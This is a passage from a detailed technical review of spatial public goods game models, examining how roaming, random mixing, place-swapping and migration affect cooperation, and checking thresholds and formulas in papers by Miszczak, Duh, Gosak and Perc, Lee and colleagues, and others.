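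Roaming has a weaker effect with asynchronous updating, and for Moore groups the effect almost disappears over the range of values that Miszczak tried. The asynchronous updating may also be unusual. In the pseudocode, the program calculates everyone's payoffs before anyone copies, whichever kind of updating it uses, so players who take turns would compare payoffs from before the latest changes. For example, a defector with a high payoff might switch to cooperation, and the next player might copy this cooperation because of the payoff earned by defecting. This cannot happen in the usual procedure that Szolnoki and Perc describe, because the program recalculates the two players' payoffs for each comparison.

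Roaming matters most under the second copying rule, which is the Fermi rule with the noise reduced to zero. Miszczak finds that the share of cooperators increases under this rule only when some agents roam. Both sets of asynchronous runs use the same order of events, so the difference between them comes from the noise.

A likely reason is that players with fixed groups can get stuck. They only copy members of their own interaction group, so a player with one partner can only ever copy that partner. Without noise, a defector never changes if its few partners always earn less, even if a neighboring cooperator outside its group earns more. Redrawing the group would give this defector someone new to copy. Under the Fermi rule, occasional errors already stop most players from getting stuck, so roaming has less effect.

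Some players remain stuck even with noise. If two neighbours have each drawn only the other, neither can copy anyone else, and once both defect they defect for good. On the von Neumann lattice, a player has one partner with probability 1/4, and that partner is a particular neighbour with probability 1/4. Any two neighbours therefore form such a closed pair with probability (1/16)², or 1/256. A lattice of 64 × 64 players has 8,192 pairs of neighbours, so about 32 are closed, containing 1.6 per cent of the population. On the Moore lattice there should be only about four closed pairs. A pair opens when a member who is a roaming agent draws someone else, so a little roaming can remove the last few defectors without making cooperation more profitable.

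### Why redrawing changes little on the lattice

A roaming agent on the lattice always draws its group from the same few neighbours. On average, it draws 2.5 of its four von Neumann neighbours, so each current partner has a 5/8 chance of being in the next group too. In the Moore neighbourhood, the chance is 9/16. Over many rounds, a roaming agent plays with all its neighbours about equally often, much as players do in Han and colleagues' model of partial groups. A cooperator inside a cluster keeps drawing other members of the cluster, so even a large share of roaming agents does not eliminate spatial reciprocity.

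The thresholds at δ = 0 also depend heavily on the small size of the groups. If all n members of a game contribute, they put in n in total and together get back r from their own contributions. Averaged over all games, contributions therefore return more to the contributors than they put in once r exceeds the mean group size, whatever strategies the others follow. With one to four partners plus the organiser, the mean group size is 3.5, which is also the value of r above which Miszczak finds cooperators dominant on the von Neumann lattice.

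In random von Neumann groups, cooperators therefore dominate from about the point where a contribution, on average, returns its full value to the contributor. The threshold value of r is about 1.00 times the mean group size, compared with 1.10 times in full groups of five, where cooperators take over at r = 5.49. The threshold is about 36 per cent lower in the random groups, but only about 9 per cent lower relative to group size, and some of that 9 per cent may be due to the difference between dominating and taking over completely. Random Moore groups have a mean size of 5.5 and a threshold of 4.75, or 0.86 times that size, so cooperators there do gain something from their neighbours.

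### Drawing partners from the whole population

In the other version of the model, players can draw partners from anywhere on the grid, and their positions have no effect on the game. Miszczak tests two ways of setting the group size. In the first, every player draws exactly K partners. In the second, each player picks a number between 1 and K uniformly at random and draws that many partners, and a roaming agent picks a new number each time it redraws.

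Without roaming, this gives a random network with fixed links, so a cooperator keeps the same partners and can do well if they also cooperate. If everyone roamed, the groups would be close to those of a well-mixed population. Increasing δ therefore moves the model from stable partnerships towards constantly changing ones, a much bigger change than on the lattice. In a population of 64 × 64 players with K = 6, a roaming agent has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing any particular old partner again.

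A player also meets more partners than it draws, because others can draw it. Let d be the number of players in the population. If everyone draws exactly K partners, each of the d − 1 other players draws a given player with probability K/(d − 1). The player has drawn K of these others itself, leaving d − 1 − K who can add to its partners. The mean number of different partners is therefore

K + (d − 1 − K) × K/(d − 1) = 2K − K²/(d − 1).

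In a large population the last term is negligible, and the mean is about 2K. For K = 4 and 32 × 32 players, the mean is 7.98. Miszczak's exact formula differs very slightly from this one but has the same limit.

If each player draws between 1 and K partners, the mean number drawn is (1 + K)/2. Each draw involves one player drawing and another being drawn, so on average a player is also drawn by (1 + K)/2 others. A player therefore has 1 + K partners on average, ignoring the rare cases in which two players draw each other. Miszczak gives the same limit, but the article's longer formula has an extra factor of 2 in a denominator and would approach 3(1 + K)/4 instead.

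On the lattice, two players often draw each other, so a player's number of partners is well below twice the number drawn. A player and a von Neumann neighbour each draw the other with probability 5/8, so at least one draws the other with probability 1 − (3/8)² = 0.86. With four neighbours, a player has 3.4 partners on average. The table compares this with the other versions, using the limits for a large population.

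| Where partners come from | Number drawn | Mean number drawn | Mean number of different partners | Mean group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann neighbourhood | 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Moore neighbourhood | 1 to 8 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| whole population | exactly 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| whole population | 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| whole population | 1 to 6 | 3.5 | 7 | 4.5 |
| whole population | 1 to 8 | 4.5 | 9 | 5.5 |

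When everyone draws exactly four partners, a player has about eight in total, but they do not all share one pool because each game has only five members. Miszczak compares this case with the Moore lattice because of the number of partners. But group size determines how harsh the dilemma is at a given r, and this case's group size is closer to that of the full von Neumann neighbourhood.

### A little roaming helps and a lot can harm

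When every player draws exactly K partners, Miszczak finds that roaming agents clearly increase cooperation. The simulations use 32 × 32 players, synchronous updating and 2,048 steps, with 50 runs for each setting. For larger K, however, cooperators have trouble reaching a high share, as expected, because the dilemma is harsher in larger groups at the same r. Both strategies also survive in a narrower range of settings than on the lattice.

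Miszczak gets more stable results when the number of partners also varies. Here the population has 64 × 64 players, and for K above 3 some roaming lowers the r at which cooperators dominate. For K = 6 and K = 8, cooperators are more common at δ = 0.1 than without roaming across the values of r that Miszczak considers, but at δ = 0.4 their share rises more slowly with r than without roaming.

This comparison is hard to reconcile with the article's claim that roaming shares from 0.1 to 0.5 reduce the r that cooperators need. At least for K = 6 and K = 8, a share of 0.4 seems to be past the point where roaming helps. The useful range may be wider for K = 10, but the plots for these runs stop at δ = 0.4, so they provide no evidence for shares above that.

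Too much roaming is harmful, plausibly because cooperators with constantly changing partners cannot keep sharing with one another. The benefit of a little roaming is harder to explain, and Miszczak does not offer a detailed mechanism. Closed pairs may matter on the lattice, but they hardly ever form here. With K = 6 and 64 × 64 players, only about one run in seventy would contain any. When K = 6, about 3 per cent of players have not been drawn by anyone, and no one can copy them until a roaming agent draws them. Roaming agents might therefore help successful strategies to spread further, but testing this would require a model in which players redraw only the people they copy, and not the people they play with.

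Miszczak also suggests that the right amount of roaming can reproduce behaviour found in scale-free networks, where a few players have very many links. Santos, Santos and Pacheco showed in 2008 that such networks promote cooperation. But Miszczak's players draw at most K partners, with each possible number of partners equally likely, and the resulting network isn't scale-free. The comparison is based on both models producing more cooperation, which can happen for different reasons.

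### The best roaming share

Miszczak sets a target for cooperation, usually an average share of 98 per cent, and for each roaming share δ finds the lowest r at which the population reaches it. The best roaming share, δ*, is the one for which this r is smallest. The article's formula takes a minimum over both δ and r, which would give a value of r, but according to the text δ* is the roaming share that produces that value.

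Miszczak estimates δ* for maximum group choices from K = 4 to K = 12, on grids with 16, 32 and 64 sites on a side, and repeats the estimates with a target of 90 per cent. The best share of roaming players grows with K and depends little on population size.

The cause of this growth is hard to identify because several things change along with K. Players have more partners, take part in more games and share each pool with more people. The r that cooperators need also rises, so the best share for K = 10 comes from runs at a higher r than the best share for K = 4. Miszczak acknowledges that group size was not the main parameter of the study. Varying the number of partners while holding the ratio of r to mean group size constant would remove at least one of these differences.

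The estimates of δ* may also be imprecise. If every run ends with only one strategy left, an average of 98 per cent over 50 runs means that cooperators won 49 of them, and one more loss would put the setting below that target. A target of 90 per cent means 45 wins out of 50, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Averages are smoother when populations keep some of both strategies, so the problem is worst where mixed outcomes are rare. The smallest grid has 150 runs per setting, which helps, but with only 256 players, one strategy can more easily die out by chance.

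### Whether longer runs would give the same answer

Most of the runs with partners from the whole population last 2,048 steps, and Miszczak averages the share of cooperators over roughly the last thousand. Perc and colleagues recommend at least ten thousand steps for lattice models. A population can change very slowly when r is close to a threshold, so a run that stops too early counts as a mixture even if cooperators would eventually have won. Roaming agents could therefore appear to lower the threshold when they only help cooperators win sooner.

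Short runs are probably a greater problem on the lattice, where a strategy has to spread from neighbour to neighbour, than in the version without distances. The lattice comparison uses equally short runs, so the small or negative effect of roaming it found may not be the final outcome either. Miszczak shows two much longer runs of 32,768 steps, one with each kind of updating, and finds that the kind of updating greatly affects how stable the population is. Both use r = 6, δ = 0.1 and up to six partners, so they cannot show whether the threshold shifts in longer runs.

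They also show a case that is rather easy for cooperators. With one to six partners, the mean group size is 4.5, and in a group of that size each unit contributed at r = 6 returns 1.33 to the contributor. Only players with six partners lose by contributing to their own game. Roaming could still affect how quickly cooperation spreads, but most of the games are no longer social dilemmas.

### Who benefits from roaming

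Players cannot copy roaming from one another, so we cannot tell from the model whether roaming would spread. A small share of roaming players might help the population while doing worse themselves than players who keep their partners. If players could copy both strategy and roaming, roaming might then disappear, or it might spread past the point where it is useful. The code on Modeling Commons can already calculate the share of cooperators among roaming players, but Miszczak reports only the share in the whole population. Reporting separate shares for roaming players and the rest would at least show which group cooperates more.

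The results also cannot separate the benefit of having some stable groups from the effect of a low overall rate of change, because Miszczak varies only δ, the share of players who roam, and keeps the redraw probability fixed. At δ = 0.1, with a redraw probability of 1/2, about 5 per cent of all groups change in each round, and nine tenths of the players keep the groups they drew at the start. The same number of groups would change each round if every player redrew with a probability of 0.05, but everyone's group would eventually change.

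## How frequent mixing breaks up clusters of cooperators

If every player drew a completely new group from the whole population each round, cooperators could no longer share mostly with one another, because their partners would change every time. Miszczak's model approaches this state when most players roam and can draw partners from anywhere. Mixing is slower in most other models, where players swap places or wander one site at a time, and can copy one another and form new clusters between moves. The outcome then depends on how far players move and how often they move relative to how often they copy.

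### What cooperators lose in random groups

In random groups, cooperators and defectors have, on average, the same number of cooperators among the other members. A cooperator therefore earns on average 1 − r/G less per game than a defector, which is the part of its own contribution that it doesn't get back. This difference doesn't depend on how common cooperators are. It is smaller than the difference of 1 between a cooperator and a defector in the same group, because a cooperator's group has on average one more contributor than a defector's, counting the cooperator itself.

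At r = 3.74, where cooperators begin to survive on the fixed von Neumann lattice, a cooperator in random groups of five earns 0.25 less per game than a defector, or 1.26 less over five games. At a straight border, a cooperator's five games contain 11 more cooperators in total than those of the defector facing it. Five of the 11 are the cooperator itself, counted once per game, as it would be in random groups. The other six come from its position next to a cluster, and complete mixing removes them. Each adds r/5 to its payoff, so together they add 4.49 and turn a deficit of 1.26 into a lead of 3.23.

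By this calculation, a cooperator at the border would stay ahead of defectors until mixing removed about 70 per cent of the benefit. The real margin is much smaller, because borders are ragged and cooperators barely survive at r = 3.74 even when groups never change. At this value of r, any loss of clustering should eliminate them unless mixing also helps them in some other way.

### Random groups in simulations

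When Flores and colleagues drew new groups at each time step, cooperators needed r > G to survive. One strategy always took over the whole population, whether payoffs came from one game or all of them.

Their explanation rests on symmetry. When a cooperator and a defector compare payoffs, the cooperator is as likely to have two more cooperating partners than the defector as two fewer. These cases balance out, so the result depends on the cases where both have the same number, and in those the cooperator earns more only if r > G. Whichever strategy this favours has the advantage whether it is rare or common, so it can take over. On a fixed lattice, by contrast, cooperators can do well inside a cluster while defectors do well at its edge.

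Cooperation needs a higher r if the two players who compare payoffs also belong to each other's groups. With one game per player, no r is high enough. With all five games, Flores and colleagues find that cooperation can survive above some finite r larger than G. Their weights for shared games put this threshold at 25/3, or about 8.3, which is also the r at which a lone cooperator on the lattice earns as much as the defectors around it. The threshold would be the same on a von Neumann lattice if all players changed places at random before every comparison, because neighbours there always share two games.

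Flores and colleagues also mention a more thorough kind of mixing, in which each player plays with the entire population at once. Cooperation then died out at every setting they studied. The group size G equals the population size in this case, so on a lattice of 10,000 sites r would have to exceed 10,000 for cooperation to survive.

### Swapping places on a full lattice

When every site has a player, two players can mix by swapping places. In *Mixing protocols in the public goods game*, Duh, Gosak and Perc (2020) asked how much mixing it takes before a square lattice behaves like a well-mixed population. They tried nearest-neighbour mixing, random mixing and a combination of the two, each at different frequencies. Nearest-neighbour mixing had to be more frequent than random mixing to reach the well-mixed limit. The two gave almost the same results when mixing was very rare or very frequent,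 and differed most at intermediate frequencies.

The payoffs after a single swap suggest why distance matters. With r = 4 on the von Neumann lattice and all five games counted, a cooperator at a straight border earns 9.4 before any swap, and the defector facing it earns 5.6. The table shows the payoffs after these two exchange places, and after a cooperator deep inside a large cluster exchanges places with a defector far outside it.

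| Player after the swap | Its payoff | Highest payoff among neighbours with the other strategy |
|---|---|---|
| cooperator one step outside the border | 3 | 12 |
| defector one step inside the border | 12 | 13.4 |
| cooperator alone among defectors | −1 | 1.6 |
| defector alone among cooperators | 16 | 13.4 |

After a swap across the border, the cooperator is likely to become a defector. But the defector it swapped with now has a neighbour deeper in the cluster who earns more, and with κ = 0.5 it copies that neighbour with probability 0.94 when it compares their payoffs. The border can therefore return to where it was if the defector makes this comparison before its other neighbours copy it. A long-distance swap is harder to repair. At any r below 25/3, the stranded cooperator earns less than all its neighbours, while the defector inside the cluster earns more than all of its neighbours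 and can start to spread.

Most swaps between nearest neighbours also leave the pattern unchanged, because inside a cluster they only exchange one cooperator for another. A player who moves only by nearest-neighbour swaps drifts at random, so it needs about 400 swaps to travel 20 sites, a distance that one swap with a randomly chosen player can cover.

Duh and colleagues also found that the average size of a cooperator cluster grew almost exponentially with the share of cooperators. The relationship was nearly the same whether that share rose because of a higher r, less frequent mixing or a shift from random to nearest-neighbour swaps. This fits the idea that mixing harms cooperators by shrinking their clusters, but it is weak evidence of cause and effect, because even cooperators placed at random form larger connected clusters as their number grows.

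Mixing also harms cooperators on networks other than lattices. In *Public goods games on random hyperbolic graphs*, Duh, Gosak and Perc (2021) placed players on networks with realistic features, such as a few very well-connected members. Both assortative mixing, in which similar players mix, and disassortative mixing, in which dissimilar players mix, made cooperators less successful. The two kinds differed most when mixing was rare, whereas on the lattice the difference between protocols peaked at intermediate frequencies. *The Impact of Complex Interactions on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Duh, Gosak and Perc, 2025), an overview of this work, describes mixing as players exchanging places once every set number of Monte Carlo steps. In disassortative mixing, for instance, a player at the edge of the network may trade places with one near its centre.

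### Moving through empty sites

Other models leave part of the lattice empty so that players can move without swapping. The population density ρ is the fraction of sites with a player. In the simplest kind of random movement, each player picks one of its four nearest sites at random and, if the site is empty, moves there with a fixed probability m. Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon used this rule for the prisoner's dilemma in *Does mobility decrease cooperation?* (2007).

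Higher density limits movement in such a model, because a player who picks a site at random finds it empty with a probability of about 1 − ρ. With m = 0.5, a player moves in about 25 per cent of steps at ρ = 0.5 but in only 5 per cent at ρ = 0.9. Density also affects group size. If players occupy sites at random, a von Neumann group has 1 + 4ρ members on average, so a sparse lattice has smaller groups and a milder dilemma at the same r. Comparing densities therefore mixes the effect of movement with that of group size, and some densities suit cooperators better than others even without movement.

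The effect of movement depends on how often players move relative to how often they imitate, because clusters form and recover through imitation. If players imitate many times between moves, a defector who moves to the edge of a cluster has time to copy the cooperators there. If players move many times between imitations, they have new neighbours at nearly every comparison, and nobody benefits for long from having cooperators nearby.

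Zhang (2024) directly varied the ratio of attempted moves to chances to copy in *Evolution of cooperation among fairness-seeking agents in spatial public goods game*. On each turn, a player tries to move with a fixed probability. Otherwise, it copies its most successful neighbour if that neighbour earned more. A movement probability of 0.1 gives one attempt to move for every nine chances to copy, and 0.4 gives two for every three. The lattice has 50 × 50 sites and von Neumann groups.

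At r = 3, with no movement, cooperation fell steadily as density rose from 0.6 to 1. With a movement probability of 0.01, cooperation peaked at a density of about 0.85. With 0.1 the peak was higher, near 0.87, and with 0.2 and 0.3 it was lower. At probabilities of 0.4 and above, clusters broke up and cooperation dropped sharply at every density. At r = 3.2, cooperation stayed high even with more movement, although movement reduced it at low densities.

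Instead of moving at random, these players choose the site, among their own and the adjacent empty ones, where the neighbours' payoffs are most equal. Zhang's rule treats a site with at most one neighbour as perfectly equal, so players move towards sparse places as well as uniform clusters. The results show that the balance between moving and copying matters in a group game on a lattice, but the best rate of movement may differ when players move at random.

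### Random movement when players can abstain

Two studies combine movement with an optional public goods game. This game adds a third strategy, the loner, who stays out and receives a fixed payoff, which is 1 in both studies. Loners do better than a group of defectors, who earn nothing, and cooperators do better than loners when r > 2. Defectors exploit cooperators, so the three strategies can replace one another in a cycle.

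*Coupled dynamics of mobility and pattern formation in optional public goods games* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2012) used a 200 × 200 lattice with Moore neighbourhoods and counted one game per player. Cooperators and defectors could move at random with a fixed probability (the free-floating probability), and they were also more likely to leave a site after losing money there. With r = 2.5 and a free-floating probability of 0.01, cooperators did best at a density of 0.28, where they filled the population. When the probability was 0.1, the best density fell to 0.1 and cooperators reached only 86 per cent.

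Zhong and colleagues also recorded the value of r above which loners disappear and only cooperators and defectors remain. The last column of the table shows the mean group size, 1 + 8ρ, for players who occupy sites at random.

| Density | Free-floating probability | Loners disappear above r ≈ | Mean group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
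| 0.5 | 0.01 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

At a density of 0.3, faster floating raised this value from 4 to 5.5, about as much as raising the density to 0.5 did. Zhong and colleagues attribute both effects to more frequent encounters between different strategies, which let defectors into cooperator clusters. They predict the value from the mean group size, which they take to be 9ρ. This formula treats the central site as if it could be empty too. Using 1 + 8ρ brings the prediction closer to the simulations at the two lower densities, though not at 0.8. Neither formula includes floating, so neither can account for its effect.

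Floating did the most harm in sparse populations. Zhong and colleagues fitted a power law to the share of cooperators at r = 2.5. Under this fit, ten times as much floating cuts the share by about 42 per cent at a density of 0.3 but by only 15 per cent at 0.7. In a dense population most players already belong to one connected cluster, so movement brings fewer new encounters.

Cooperation fell steadily as the free-floating probability rose, with no sign that an intermediate value was best. But players who lost money could leave even when this probability was low, so the simulations have no case without movement. A little random movement might still help in a population that otherwise does not move, even if it adds nothing when players who lose money can already leave.

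Players move at random in *Towards Rock-paper-scissors patterns in the Optional Public Goods Game under random mobility* (Valverde, da Silva and Stock, 2016). Each player picks a random neighbouring site. If the site is empty, the player moves there with probability p. If it is occupied, the player copies that neighbour if the neighbour earned more. The balance between moving and copying therefore depends on density as well as p. If players are spread randomly over the lattice, they make about two moves for every chance to copy at ρ = 0.2 and p = 0.5, and about one move for every 133 chances at ρ = 0.4 and p = 0.005.

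With r = 5, each of the three strategies was the most common in turn in both of these cases. At ρ = 0.6 and p = 0.005 there were no cycles, and at higher densities they appeared only sporadically. Low density thus seems to matter more than a particular speed. Valverde and colleagues link the change to the percolation threshold of about 0.59, below which players need to move to meet anyone from another cluster.

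The cycles also weakened as the lattice grew, following a power law. Distant regions of a large lattice can cycle out of step, which would hide the cycles in the population totals, so the effect may depend partly on lattice size. Sparse lattices may also favour cooperators because of how the payoff formula treats isolated players. If a player counts as a member of its own group, as in the standard game, a cooperator with no neighbours earns r − 1 = 4, four times a loner's payoff. At ρ = 0.2, about 41 per cent of randomly placed players have no neighbours. Zhong and colleagues avoid this advantage by giving such players the loner's payoff.

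### The best speed on a plane

The clearest rise and fall of cooperation under random movement comes from a model without a lattice. In *Velocity-enhanced Cooperation of Moving Agents playing Public Goods Games* (Cardillo, Meloni and colleagues, 2012), players move on a continuous plane. In each time step, every player moves a distance v in a random direction and then forms a group with everyone within a distance of 1. There are on average two players per unit of area, so a typical player has about six neighbours, making a group of seven. Players take part in their own game and in all their neighbours' games.

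Cardillo and colleagues set r = 5.75, at which cooperators and defectors coexist when nobody moves. As the players' speed v rose from very low values, cooperation increased well above its level without movement, peaked at v ≈ 0.02, and then declined. No cooperators remained beyond v ≈ 0.1. At v = 0.1, cooperators took over only when r reached about 7, the mean group size, as in a well-mixed population. At speeds that favored cooperation, cooperators first appeared and completely took over at lower values of r than without movement.

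They explain the peak as a compromise between moving, which lets players find cooperators elsewhere, and staying together long enough for a cluster to grow. Judging from the model's geometry, a player loses on average about one neighbour every ten steps at v = 0.02 and about one every two steps at v = 0.1, though many of these neighbours soon come back.

Losing one neighbour out of six every two steps is enough to eliminate cooperation, probably because clusters recover slowly. Players copy only those who earned more, with a probability equal to the payoff difference divided by the largest possible difference. Most actual differences are much smaller than this maximum, so players rarely copy. With faster copying, the best mixing speed would probably be higher.

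The plane also differs from a lattice in ways that could affect the benefit of moving. Any number of players can crowd into a small area, and the number of neighbours varies between players and changes as they move. Unlike on the plane, neighbours on a lattice with one player per site can block a move, especially inside a dense cluster, so speeds on the plane don't translate into lattice movement rates.

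*Diffusion-induced instabilities promote cooperation in eco-evolutionary networks* (2026) simulates another group game without a lattice, in which cooperators and defectors move at different rates. The game runs on a scale-free network of 1,000 nodes with an average of ten links per node, and each node holds both cooperators and defectors. Without movement, defectors outnumbered cooperators at every node. When the two strategies moved at different rates, cooperators became the majority at some well-connected nodes, while defectors gathered at nodes with few links. The benefit depends on differences in movement between the strategies and on differences between the nodes. A regular lattice has no well-connected nodes where cooperators could gather.

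### What a slow move does at a cluster's border

For random movement on lattices with empty sites, the evidence of a benefit comes mainly from two-player games. Yang, Wang and Wang (2010), in *Universal role of migration in the evolution of cooperation*, give a detailed account of what happens at a border in the prisoner's dilemma. They start with a cross of five cooperators surrounded by defectors, which is stable when nobody moves, and consider four moves:

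- A cooperator steps out among the defectors and becomes a defector.
- A defector steps into the cluster and becomes a cooperator.
- A defector moves further away from the cluster, and nothing changes.
- A cooperator at the edge steps inwards, and the cluster grows from five cooperators to twelve.

The last move helps because several players can share a site in this model. The cooperator who steps inwards becomes an extra partner for the cooperators around it. Their payoffs rise, so nearby defectors copy them. If moves are rare, the cluster has time to expand before the next move disturbs it.

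This explanation applies poorly to public goods games on a lattice with one player per site, where a cooperator can move into a gap but not into a full cluster. Even if players could share sites, they would gain less from an extra cooperator than in the prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperating partner there adds a full payoff of 1, whereas a newcomer to a public goods game also takes a share of the pool. If a fifth cooperator joins a game with four cooperators and one defector, everyone's share rises from 4r/5 to 5r/6, an increase of only 0.13 at r = 4. In an all-cooperator game, each member gets r − 1 however many join, although players may still gain from taking part in more games.

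Random movement can help cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma even when players can't share sites. In *Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation* (2008), Sicardi, Fort and colleagues describe two opposing effects. Moving players meet more partners, which brings the population closer to random mixing. But empty sites and movement reduce local competition and can help cooperators avoid exploitation. *Percolation and cooperation with mobile agents* (2014) summarises the lattice results as favouring cooperation under fairly broad conditions, as long as players don't move too fast. Both effects could occur in group games too, but their balance may differ, because a single defector who moves next to a cluster can draw on several pools at once.

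The effect of movement also depends on how players change strategy. In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), players learn from the rewards of their own past actions instead of copying neighbours. When they had no information about their neighbourhood, cooperation was lower with movement than without it, but it depended only weakly on the movement rate and was lowest when moves were very rare. A threshold above which movement harms cooperation may therefore be specific to models in which cooperation spreads by imitation, because clustered cooperators in those models need time to convert the players around them.

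## Moving away from neighbours who do not contribute

A player who moves at random is as likely to leave a group of cooperators as a group of defectors. If players leave only when too few of their neighbours cooperate, cooperators who meet stay together. But defectors also do better next to cooperators, so they have the same reason to leave other defectors, and some will end up at the edge of a cluster of cooperators. Whether the rule helps cooperation depends largely on what happens when they arrive.

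### Four strategies on a partly filled lattice

Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, who studied selective cooperators, also built a model in which players can copy the ability to move. In *When costly migration helps to improve cooperation* (2022), four strategies compete: fixed cooperators, fixed defectors, mobile cooperators and mobile defectors. Mobile players pay a fee f to watch their neighbours, whether or not they move. A fixed defector who copies a mobile cooperator starts to cooperate and becomes mobile.

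The lattice has von Neumann neighbourhoods, and some of its sites are empty. Each update has three steps:

1. The program picks a player at random.
2. If the player is mobile, it checks its neighbours. If fewer than half of them cooperate, or if it has no neighbours, it moves to a random empty site among the four nearest.
3. The player picks a random neighbour at its current site. The program adds up both players' payoffs from all their games, subtracts f from the payoff of anyone who is mobile, and applies the Fermi rule.

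Mobile players don't compare sites before they move, so the new site can be worse than the old one. A player with four neighbours can't leave, however those neighbours behave, because no adjacent site is empty.

Lee and colleagues used a lattice of 400 × 400 sites, with κ = 0.1 and f = 0.08, and began each run with the four strategies placed at random. The fee is small compared with the contribution of 1 that a cooperator makes to every game, but with so little noise it still affects who copies whom. When a mobile and a fixed player have the same payoff before the fee, the mobile player copies the fixed one with probability 0.69, and the fixed player copies the mobile one with probability 0.31. At κ = 0.5, the first probability would be only 0.54.

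### Density when nobody moves

For comparison, Lee and colleagues ran the model with only the two fixed strategies. Cooperation was most common at a density of about 0.6, especially at modest r. They explain that near this density, which is close to the percolation threshold of 0.59, empty sites limit the number of cooperators a defector can exploit, but the players still form one connected population, so cooperation can spread by copying from one region to another. Smaller groups must also help, since groups average only 3.4 members at this density.

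Well below the threshold, the population breaks up into small islands. Each island soon settles on one strategy, and the share of cooperators stays near one half almost regardless of r. The payoffs on the smallest islands explain why r has so little effect. On an island of two, the players share two games, one centred on each. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator earns r − 2 and the defector r, so the defector earns more at any r. In a row of three with a defector at one end, the cooperator in the middle earns 13r/6 − 3 and the defector 7r/6. The cooperator earns more once r exceeds 3, so r can affect the outcome, but only on islands of three or more players.

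Many players have no neighbours. If players occupy sites at random, 32 per cent are isolated at ρ = 0.25 and 66 per cent at ρ = 0.1. Isolated players have nobody to copy, so they keep their initial strategy, and about half of them count as cooperators for that reason alone. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the survival of cooperators at very low r in sparse populations as an artefact.

### Movement helps in sparse populations

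Adding the mobile strategies at ρ = 0.25 raised cooperation well above the level for fixed players, even at low r. Mobile players without neighbours keep walking until they meet someone, so the islands no longer stay separate. Movement also brings defectors to cooperators, but a defector who reaches an established group of cooperators usually becomes a cooperator.

Even a small group of cooperators can convert a mobile defector. Suppose four cooperators form a square block and a defector stops next to one of them. The defector takes part in two games and earns 5r/4 before the fee. The cooperator beside it takes part in four games and earns 13r/4 − 4, which is more whenever r > 2. At r = 3 the payoffs are 3.75 and 5.75, so the defector is almost certain to copy the cooperator when it compares them. It compares them immediately, because a player who has just moved goes straight to the copying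 step. A lone cooperator who stops next to a defector switches to defection just as reliably, so movement favours cooperators only once they are in groups.

Cooperators never took over completely in these sparse populations. Some islands ended up with only fixed defectors, who couldn't leave, and the nearby mobile cooperators had enough cooperating neighbours, so they stayed where they were. The defectors earned nothing but had no contact with anyone who earned more.

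The gain at low density also occurs under conditions that are mild for cooperators. At ρ = 0.25, randomly placed players form groups of two on average, and at r = 3 a group of two poses no dilemma. The dilemma appears when mobile players gather into groups of more than three.

### Movement can do harm near the percolation threshold

At ρ = 0.65 and low r, cooperation was more common when nobody could move. The difference disappeared at higher r. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower cooperation among mobile players to clustering. Mobile players stop moving once they have found enough cooperators, so the population gathers in compact clusters with wide gaps between them. A density of 0.65 is only just enough to connect randomly placed players across the lattice, and clustering breaks that connection. This hardly matters at high r, because cooperators can win in each cluster separately.

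Lee and colleagues measured bunching by calculating the chance that two adjacent sites are both occupied. For randomly placed players at a density of ρ = 0.65, it is 0.65², or 0.42. With mobile strategies at r = 3.4, it rose to 0.60. Dividing these figures by the density gives the chance that a site next to a given player is occupied, which rises from 0.65 to about 0.92. The paper incorrectly describes the undivided figures as this chance.

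Bunching may also do harm by enlarging groups, which makes the dilemma harsher. A player has 2.6 neighbours on average before bunching and 3.7 afterwards, so the mean group size grows from 3.6 to 4.7. At r = 3.4, a contributor in a group of average size then gets back 0.72 of each unit contributed instead of 0.94. Comparing the fixed and mobile models at the same ratio of r to mean group size would show how much of the loss comes from larger groups and how much from the population becoming disconnected.

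### Why mobile defectors disappear first

Mobile defectors died out in most of the conditions that Lee and colleagues tried, partly because of the fee. When defectors have no cooperators nearby, fixed players earn 0 and mobile players earn −0.08, so the fee alone always leaves the mobile ones worse off. Mobile cooperators can gain whole units of payoff by finding one another, which is far more than the fee.

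But fixed defectors outlast mobile ones even when there is no fee (f = 0). When the program picks a fixed defector, its neighbours are probably fixed defectors too, so copying one of them changes nothing. When it picks a mobile defector, the player first moves away from its neighbours and may then meet a fixed defector. Their payoffs are equal, so the mobile defector copies the fixed one with probability one half and loses its mobility. Mobile defectors also run into clusters of cooperators and become cooperators themselves, whereas fixed defectors meet cooperators only when a cluster grows to reach them. These results suggest that moving itself handicaps mobile defectors more than the unequal effect of the fee, which Lee and colleagues emphasise.

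Mobile defectors survive only when the lattice is crowded and r has an intermediate value at which cooperators and defectors can coexist. They then live next to fixed cooperators, whose contributions more than cover the fee, and they can leave other defectors, which gives them an advantage over fixed defectors. Mobile cooperators do badly in the same conditions because there are too few empty sites for them to get away from defectors, so they pay the fee without benefiting from it.

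Mobile cooperators also decline, but later. In a run at r = 4 and ρ = 0.65, both mobile and fixed cooperators declined at first, while the strategies were still well mixed. The mobile ones declined less because they could escape defectors. Clusters then formed and both kinds spread. As defectors became rare, mobile and fixed cooperators increasingly met each other. They earned the same from their games, but the fee left the mobile ones with less, so their share peaked and then fell. Lee and colleagues call this the Moor effect, after a character in a Schiller play who is no longer wanted once he has done his work.

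In sparse populations this decline is weaker. A group of only mobile cooperators has no fixed cooperators to copy, so its members keep paying the fee indefinitely. If the fee is very high, the mobile strategies die out everywhere and only the two fixed strategies remain.

### Leaving defectors or approaching cooperators

Mobile players in this model have a rule for when to leave but none for where to go. *Leaving bads provides better outcome than approaching goods in a social dilemma* (Xiao, Chen and Szolnoki, 2020) gives players a direction and compares two motives for choosing it. Players move on a continuous plane at a constant speed v and play with everyone within a distance of 1. A weight β sets their direction. At β = 0, they head towards neighbouring cooperators, and at β = 1 they head away from neighbouring defectors. A neighbour at half the distance has four times the influence.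 A separate repulsive force keeps players from overlapping.

Cooperators and defectors follow the same rule. The synergy factor is r = 5.75 and there are two players per unit of area, as in the study by Cardillo and colleagues that found a best speed for random movement.

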